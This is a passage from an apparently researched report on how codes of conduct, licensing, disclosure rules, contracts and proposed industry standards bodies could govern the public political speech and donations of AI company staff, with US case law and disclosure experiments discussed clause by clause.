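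In *New York Republican State Committee v. SEC* (2019), the same court upheld FINRA's version of the rule. Two state Republican parties argued that the rule discouraged donations and that the SEC had too little evidence of corruption. The court applied the somewhat less demanding test it uses for limits on contributions to candidates. It decided that recent scandals were enough evidence and did not require proof that brokers would otherwise bribe officials.

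Courts have been less tolerant when a state cannot explain why it needs a complete ban. Pennsylvania banned people with significant stakes in casinos from making any political donation in the state. A federal appeals court struck down the ban in *Deon v. Barasch* (2020) because the state had not shown that limiting the size of donations would fail to prevent corruption.

Courts would probably uphold a pay-to-play rule for AI companies that sell to governments, but the rule would miss most of the donations that critics complain about. If a state paid OpenAI $10 million a year and adopted the two-year ban, an executive's $1,000 gift to the governor could cost the company $20 million. The Brockmans' far larger gifts to Leading the Future would normally cost it nothing, because the financial rules cover gifts to officials, not to independent super PACs. The rule would also rarely cover gifts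 to state legislators such as Alex Bores, because they write laws but don't usually award contracts.

### Lawyers' public statements

Lawyers need a licence from the state where they practise. Anyone can complain about a lawyer to the state's disciplinary body, and the state's courts can suspend or disbar the lawyer after a hearing.

Most US states limit what lawyers may say about a trial they are involved in. Dominic Gentile, a defence lawyer in Las Vegas, held a press conference in 1988 a few hours after prosecutors charged his client with stealing drugs and traveller's cheques from a vault. Gentile said his client was innocent and a police detective was the likely thief. A jury later acquitted the client, but Nevada's state bar reprimanded Gentile for his remarks.

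In *Gentile v. State Bar of Nevada* (1991), five Supreme Court justices held that a state may punish a lawyer for statements that are substantially likely to prejudice a trial, a lower standard than it would have to meet to punish a newspaper. A different majority of five overturned the reprimand Dominic Gentile had received for a press conference, because Nevada's rule was too vague. The rule let lawyers describe the "general" nature of a defence "without elaboration", but didn't make clear where general description ended. Gentile had studied the rule the night before he spoke and tried to follow it. A duty to be "balanced" about AI policy would give an engineer even less guidance.

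These limits protect a particular trial, and a lawyer may argue in public for or against almost any law. However, bar rules in many states require a lawyer who speaks to legislators on a client's behalf to disclose that she represents a client. If she helps run a group that campaigns for legal reform, she must tell the group when a decision she takes part in could benefit a client. Similar rules for AI staff would give legislators useful information without restricting the opinions staff can express.

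Lawyers can also lose their licences over false public statements. In 2024 a New York court disbarred Rudy Giuliani for lying about the 2020 election to courts, legislators and the public while he represented Donald Trump. The court could check those statements against voting records.

### Doctors and the limits of a licence

A 2022 California law allowed the state's medical board to discipline doctors for giving patients false information about COVID-19 that contradicted the "contemporary scientific consensus". The law did not cover what doctors told the general public, but a federal judge still blocked it in January 2023 for several doctors who had challenged it. The judge found that the consensus on a new disease was changing and that the doctors could not tell what the law forbade. Another judge had refused to block the law a month earlier. The legislature repealed it later in 2023, before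 the appeals court had settled the dispute.

The science of catastrophic AI risk is less settled than medicine was in 2022. A licensing board that had to identify a consensus might punish the researchers who were the first to notice a new danger.

The Supreme Court has also made it harder to use licences to control speech. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection. In its latest ruling on the subject, *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a Colorado counsellor challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors (attempts to change their sexual orientation or gender identity). The Court held 8–1 that the ban regulates speech based on viewpoint when a therapist only talks with her clients, so lower courts must examine it much more strictly than they had.

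A professional's public comments have even stronger protection. Mats Järlström, an Oregon man with a degree in electrical engineering, sent officials his own analysis of how long traffic lights should stay yellow. In 2017 the state's engineering board fined him $500 for practising engineering without a licence, and the state later admitted in court that this had violated his rights. If Congress required a licence to work on frontier models, the licensing board could probably punish an engineer for faking a safety test, but punishing her for one-sided opinions on AI policy would raise a First Amendment problem.

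### What professional associations can do

AI researchers are not licensed, but some belong to professional associations with conduct codes. The largest association for computer scientists is the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adapted the ACM's code in 2019 and applies the adapted version to its members.

Parts of the AAAI's code would suit people who speak about AI policy. Members should not make deliberately false claims or speak for an organisation without authority, and they should be open about conflicts of interest. They should give objective, credible evaluations to the public as well as to employers. They must also report signs of dangerous risks, and may have to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing. Few company codes go this far. However, members who find evidence of wrongdoing in confidential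 documents should disclose it only to "appropriate authorities".

The AAAI encourages members to report breaches of its code. Its executive council can review a report, or appoint a committee to do so, and can then suspend or expel the member or impose another penalty. The ACM can also expel members. Neither association can stop anybody from working, so an engineer whom the AAAI expelled could keep her job at Google DeepMind. Many AI staff have never joined either association.

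A code might still work without punishments if it changed how people thought. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 11 short ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and told only some of them to consider the ACM's code when answering. The code made no detectable difference to the students' or the professionals' answers.

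The experiment used hypothetical dilemmas, participants saw the code only briefly, and a sample of 168 could miss a small effect. It also did not test how people behave when breaking the code carries a penalty. Still, the result gives companies reason to doubt that staff will become more careful simply because they have read a document.

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, thinks professional norms could become much stronger. In an interview published as Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022), he compared AI science to a "late-stage teenager" newly aware of its powers. He contrasted it with biomedical research, where scientists had agreed not to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos. When a researcher in China did so anyway, other scientists shunned him, conferences withdrew their invitations and journals refused his papers. Reich could think of almost no AI scientist who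 had been treated similarly for building a harmful model. He also argued that one company's code achieves little if other companies can ignore it.

The CRISPR case is good evidence for norms against conduct that nearly everyone in a field condemns, such as faking a safety test. It offers much less support for norms about policy opinions, because AI researchers disagree about whether their industry should slow down, and shunning colleagues for taking one side would punish dissent. The Chinese government also imprisoned the CRISPR researcher, so he had more to fear than professional disapproval.

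### The proposals for an AI self-regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body modeled on FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The federal government would oversee the body, and industry would mostly fund it. Its board would include independent experts and supporters of open-source AI. Developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

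Hassabis's only suggestion about individuals was that companies should adopt good practices such as "vetting key personnel". He listed this alongside cybersecurity, so he probably meant checking whether staff could be trusted with secrets, which would have little to do with what they say in public.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised the idea. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Congress could choose a different supervisor. Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal power to supervise self-regulators, but Congress has made similar arrangements for futures trading and horse racing under other agencies. Congress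 would probably have to pass a new law even if it chose the SEC, because the SEC's existing powers concern securities.

The federal plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

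Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to go ahead without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan reports that it would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors, but that nobody has explained how it would enforce them. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the companies had not settled who could join and did not expect the body's first assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models. The companies do not appear to have launched it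 by early December.

Congress has several alternatives. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Power behind it | What it would control | Rules on staff speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Voluntary at first, then a condition of release in the US | Models | None |
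| Companies' Standards Authority | Not announced | Testing, incident reports, auditors | None reported |
| MONITOR Act | A licence for each advanced model | Models | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary could block a release | Models and the pace of development | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Government could block dangerous models | Models | None reported |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a licensing system, but it would license models. A company could lose permission to release a model, while the engineers who built it could keep working and posting. The voluntary September accord also leaves engineers free to do so, and the companies will aim to have committees of their own boards review their compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

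### Critics and the antitrust problem

Critics doubt that companies would police themselves strictly. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that FINRA works only because it enforces nearly a century of securities law under the SEC's supervision. They cite Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation and expects an AI equivalent without an agency behind it to be even weaker than FINRA. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research group, told Kahn that he understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a clear plan for making it mandatory.

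Industry funding can also create a conflict of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares AI companies that pay their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to reduce this conflict by giving public representatives more board seats than industry representatives. The Council's experts recommend that AI companies not fund the writing of standards. A government regulator might instead lack money. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

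Rivals worry more about competition. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told CNBC that a small group of companies should not set the rules for everyone, according to Le360. In July, David Sacks saw merit in Hassabis's proposal, but by September he was warning of an AI cartel. These positions may be consistent, since Hassabis had proposed federal oversight and the companies' later plan had none.

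US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition, and good intentions are not a defence. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned an ethics code that banned the society's members from competing on price for contracts. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected this as a reason for suppressing competition. Shared methods for testing models would probably be lawful. An agreement to delay releases would be much riskier, and Le360 reports that the industry would need a law to protect it from antitrust claims.

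Antitrust law would also make it hard for the companies' body to discipline individuals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could require staff to accept its rules in their contracts, and each could dismiss anyone who broke them. But FINRA's most powerful sanction works because a barred broker cannot join another firm. If the three companies agreed not to hire a researcher whom their body had barred, she could accuse them of an illegal boycott. Even a regulator that Congress has recognised may need to follow fair procedures to avoid such a claim. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held the exchange liable under antitrust law because it had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone links to a Texas dealer without giving him notice, an explanation or a hearing.

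Congress could solve this problem by authorising the bars and having an agency review them. That would make a speech rule easier to enforce but harder to defend, because the government would be helping to punish political speech. It would also give competitors shared power over their critics. If Coxon had come before such a body, both companies he had criticised would have helped to run it.

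## A sample code tested clause by clause

The illustrative code below collects the main proposals for AI staff. Suppose a publicly traded frontier developer in California has everyone sign it, and it still binds them for a year after they leave.

### An illustrative code

1. When you comment in public on AI policy, say whether you speak for the company or for yourself.
2. When you comment on a proposed AI law, disclose your pay from AI companies and your shares in them.
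3. Do not state as fact anything about the risks of AI that you know to be false.
4. Do not give more than $1,000 per election to any candidate for an office that will decide AI law.
5. Present policy options impartially.
6. Obtain the company's approval before you speak in public about AI policy.

Four people have signed the sample code. A safety researcher posts on X in her own time, supporting a bill that her employer opposes. A policy advocate meets legislators on the company's behalf. The chief executive publishes essays and gives money to candidates. A former employee, who left three months ago and still owns shares in the company, criticises it publicly. The table shows who could act if each of them broke a clause, or what would prevent enforcement.

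| Clause | Can an outsider recognise a breach? | Safety researcher | Policy advocate | Chief executive | Former employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Say who is speaking | Usually | Company | Company; federal officials can ask whom she represents | Board, but the label means little | Hardly applies |
| 2. Disclose shares and pay | If the disclosure is missing, but rarely if it is false | Company, more safely if it asks for ranges | Company, more safely if it asks for ranges | Board; public filings let outsiders check | Company, but it cannot see all she owns |
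| 3. No knowing falsehoods | Rarely, without private records | Company | Company; prosecutors in some cases | Board; attorneys general, the SEC and investors in some cases | Company, mainly through a defamation suit |
| 4. Cap donations | Yes, from public records | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful | Probably unenforceable |
| 5. Be impartial | No | Probably unlawful outside work | Company, but it employs her to take sides | Board, for official statements only | Probably unenforceable |
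| 6. Get approval | No | Company, for confidential facts; doubtful for opinions | Company, for her work | Board, if it can find an independent approver | Company, for confidential facts; doubtful for opinions |

### Saying who is speaking

Clause 1 helps a legislator tell whether a statement commits the company. It should survive California's ban on controlling employees' politics, because it doesn't stop anyone from taking part in politics. The policy advocate already has a similar duty that outsiders can enforce. Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, a lobbyist must name her client if the official she is meeting asks, and knowingly breaching the Act can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000.

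Critics can object that a label takes no effort to add and, for a chief executive, means little unless the company also states its own position on the law. The clause has almost no effect on the former employee, since she has no company to speak for. A duty to say where she used to work would be more useful, though most critics in her position already do this.

### Disclosing shares and pay

Clause 2 addresses the complaint that AI staff profit from the laws they recommend, and it leaves them free to recommend what they like. A missing disclosure is easy to spot, but few people can tell whether a disclosure is accurate. A chief executive's disclosure is easier to check if the company is listed, because executives of listed companies must report most trades in their company's shares to the SEC within two business days, and the company must publish its top executives' pay every year.

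Staff might object that their finances are private. In *Hill v. NCAA* (1994), the California Supreme Court held that the state constitution's right to privacy binds private organisations as well as the government. A company would therefore be safer asking for ranges, such as "more than $1 million", than for exact sums. A former employee's finances are harder to check. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he still owned shares in OpenAI, and Anthropic would have had no routine way of tracking them.

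A more serious objection is that disclosure can make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), and Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 147 Carnegie Mellon students, who acted as either advisers or estimators. In each of six rounds, an adviser examined a jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator then read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed its value.

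Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate, and a note under their advice disclosed this. The other two groups of advisers earned more when estimators guessed too high, and a note disclosed this conflict of interest in only one of them. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| What advisers earned more for | Average advice | Amount above adviser's own private estimate | Estimators' average error | Estimators' earnings per round |
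|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses, disclosed | $16.48 | $0.82 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $7.10 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimators knew about the conflict. The estimators' guesses were about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had risen by $4, so their errors were larger. They also seem to have earned less, although the difference in earnings fell just short of statistical significance.

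Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons: advisers may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, and they may exaggerate because they expect that person to discount their advice. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) examined both reasons further.

Most participants undervalued the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Cain and his co-authors therefore ran another experiment with 261 people and the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers with a conflict suggested an average of $236,137 when the conflict was secret and $255,394 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500. A later replication found that disclosure again raised advisers' suggestions but had little or no effect on the accuracy of the people they advised.

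Other researchers have found conditions in which disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review experiments in which disclosure reduced bias because advisers had reputations to protect or listeners could punish them. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could reduce or increase bias, depending on whether advisers thought the norm was to put clients or themselves first. Cain and Banker argue that the favourable experiments mostly made it obvious when an adviser was lying, whereas in real life bias is often sincere and an adviser can plausibly deny it.

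Their reply applies well to forecasts of AI risk, which nobody can check for years, but less well to a claim that a company ran a particular safety test. Legislators also hear from rival companies and campaigners, whereas the students had one adviser at a time. Deck and Tracy suggest in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

How a conflict of interest is disclosed seems to matter too. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people can feel more pressure to follow advice after a disclosure even though they trust it less. *Insinuation Anxiety* (2019), by the same researchers, found that listeners worry less about seeming to distrust an adviser when an outside source discloses the conflict. A legislator is more likely to feel this pressure in a meeting with the policy advocate than when reading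 the researcher's post. A public register of interests would therefore probably work better than making each speaker announce her own.

Disclosure may also do some good before anyone speaks. Research by Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein, reported in Medical Xpress' *Nothing to declare* (2014), found that disclosure leads advisers to avoid conflicts when they can. The policy advocate might, for example, ask for cash instead of shares. But readers may ignore a disclosure. In a randomised trial at a medical journal, led by John (*The impact of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review*, 2019), reviewers rated papers no differently when they saw the authors' declared conflicts. The company should keep clause 2, but not as a substitute for limiting what its policy staff own.

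### Knowing falsehoods about risk

Few people would defend a right to lie about a safety test, and outside bodies can already enforce clause 3 better than any other clause, at least when the chief executive is speaking.

It is hard to prove what the speaker knew. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Even if he is right, they may not have broken clause 3. A chief executive who privately fears a catastrophe and publicly says "we take the risks seriously" has softened an opinion without stating a false fact. The clause could also forbid people to publish forecasts they do not believe, but an outsider would need their private messages to prove a breach.

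Staff might fear that the company would use the clause against critics by calling an honest mistake a lie. The word "know" gives them some protection, and it fits federal labour law, which does not protect knowingly false attacks on an employer. An independent investigator would protect them better than the company's own lawyers would. If the company sued the former employee instead, California law would let her ask the court to dismiss the case early, because her statements concerned a public issue, and the company would then have to show that it would probably win.

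### Capping donations

Clause 4 would be the easiest for outsiders to enforce if the law allowed it, because federal records list the name and employer of anyone who gives a candidate more than $200 in an election cycle. Supporters can also say that the cap leaves staff free to volunteer, speak and vote.

California's law has no obvious exception for a rule that controls only part of a person's politics, so the cap would probably be unlawful for all three serving staff. The former employee may fall outside that law, but a court could still refuse to enforce a contract that restricted her political donations. The company would also struggle to show that a donation had caused it any loss.

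The cap would also restrict the wrong people. Federal law already limits gifts to a federal candidate to $3,500 per election. Under clause 4, the 45 Anthropic employees who gave Alex Bores a total of $254,000 could have given at most $90,000 across the primary and general elections. The cap would not have affected the Brockmans' gifts to Leading the Future, because it covers only gifts to candidates and Leading the Future is a super PAC. Extending the cap to super PACs would cover those gifts, but it would also restrict more political activity and make the legal problem worse.

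### Impartiality and approval

A legislator may mistake a researcher's policy preference for a technical finding, and clause 5's duty to describe the alternatives would make the difference clearer. But outsiders could not agree on what counts as a breach. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 70% would have to decide how much space to give to people who think it is negligible. Giving them half would misrepresent her own view, but a critic could accuse her of bias if she gave them only a sentence.

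The policy advocate's position is stranger, because the company pays her to take sides. It can legally tell her to be impartial at work, but it would then have little reason to employ her. It would probably ignore the clause in her case and keep the option of enforcing it against the researcher.

Clause 6 has a better justification, because a reviewer might catch a security risk before publication. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the US government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he published without the agency's review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. But a private company has a much weaker reason to review a former engineer's opinions on legislation than the CIA had to review a book by someone who had had access to state secrets.

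The main objection to both clauses is that they would silence the insiders whom the public most needs to hear. The events of September give this objection considerable support. Two serving Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, and the day after he resigned Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The two employees would have needed permission under clause 6 from the company they were criticising, and clause 5 would have required them to present its side as well. Coxon would still have needed Anthropic's approval for a year after resigning.

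Supporters can answer that whistleblower laws override the code, so insiders could still report dangers to a regulator. But those laws protect reports of certain dangers and breaches of law, not Evan Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Supporters could also say that Anthropic might well have approved the posts, since Dario Amodei mostly agreed with Coxon. But a code also has to work at companies whose chief executives disagree with their critics.

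A narrower version of clause 6 would keep most of its benefits. The company could review posts only for confidential information and security risks, reply within two working days, and give written reasons for any refusal. If it missed the deadline, the employee could publish. Outsiders still could not see individual refusals, but the company could publish the total. The clause would also need to exempt protected disclosures and joint statements about working conditions.

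The problem with the chief executive is deciding who should approve their public statements, as Elon Musk's experience at Tesla suggests. An independent director would have more authority than a company lawyer, but few directors would want to edit essays. Clause 5 can't be fixed in the same way, because any version precise enough to enforce would no longer require impartiality. The company could instead encourage staff to mention the best objection to their view, without threatening to punish them if they don't.

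### Giving an outsider the right to enforce

The table gives outsiders few rights of their own. Four legal devices could give them more, although none would make every clause enforceable.

The company could name an outside body, such as a university or safety group, as a beneficiary of the agreement that staff sign. Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, but California lets a third party sue if the contract was made expressly for its benefit. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the state's Supreme Court held that benefiting the third party must be a motivating purpose of the contract, and that letting it sue must fit the contract's aims and what the parties reasonably expected. An agreement could meet this test by naming the outside body and stating that it may sue over clause 2.

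The outside body would still need a remedy, since it loses no money when an executive fails to disclose his shares. The agreement could let it demand a correction, or set a reasonable payment for each breach. The company and its staff might also cancel the agreement before the outside body had relied on it, unless they had promised not to. In Britain the outside body could not enforce the agreement against staff, because the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 does not let a third party enforce an employment contract against an employee.

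A company could instead give an undertaking to an attorney general. OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General ends only if both sides agree in writing, so it is much harder to withdraw than a staff handbook. But it binds only the parties, so if OpenAI promised in a similar document to publish its executives' shareholdings, the state could sue the company for breaking that promise but could not punish an executive who had hidden his shares from the company.

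Texas has used an undertaking to control what an AI company tells customers. Pieces Technologies, which sold software to hospitals, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate, and the company agreed to define such measures clearly in its advertising, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that the agreement would last five years, though the state could end it after one. A similar undertaking would suit clauses 2 and 3, because they concern facts and figures that a court can check. An attorney general who threatened a company until it promised to make its staff impartial would risk violating the First Amendment.

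If Congress required a licence for advanced models, it could make disclosure a condition of that licence. The regulator could then inspect a register of executives' and lobbyists' shares without waiting for a complaint. The regulator would need the power to impose small fines, because withdrawing a model from millions of customers over one missing entry would be disproportionate. A licence condition requiring impartiality would face much the same First Amendment challenge as a direct order to be impartial. The White House accord is voluntary, so it provides no such power.

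Government agencies are the most immediate source of pressure, because they already buy AI models and could put parts of the code into their contracts. An agency could cancel or decline to renew a contract if the company broke those terms. Members of the public could complain to the agency but could not normally enforce the contract themselves.

The First Amendment limits what an agency may demand. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county ended its contract with a rubbish haulier who criticised its commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects contractors from retaliation for their speech, but that courts must weigh this protection against the government's interests as a customer (FindLaw). According to Waste360's *Contractor Wins Free Speech Debate Courts*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor stressed that the decision concerned an existing commercial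 relationship, so it left the rights of new bidders less certain.

Conditions on government money have a similar limit. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down Congress's requirement that groups receiving money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on the Speech of Recipients of Federal Funds* (2013) explains that the government may control the message it pays for within a programme, but not what the recipient says outside it.

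Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department tested how far a customer can go in responding to a supplier's criticism. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She also accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a separate order excluding Anthropic from the department's supply chain.

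The appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's main evidence, which was that the department had included Anthropic in a $200 million contract in July 2025, when the company's views were already well known, and had kept negotiating after Amodei called for limits on AI weapons in January. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was meant for threats such as foreign sabotage, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

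An agency might try to use this ruling by writing clause 5 into a contract and excluding any company that refused it. It could then argue that it was punishing the refusal and not anyone's speech. This would probably fail, because the disputed term governed what the military could do with Claude, whereas clause 5 would govern what the company's staff say about legislation in their own time. The agency would have a much stronger case if it applied clause 2 only to staff who advise it under the contract, and clause 6 only to confidential details of that work.
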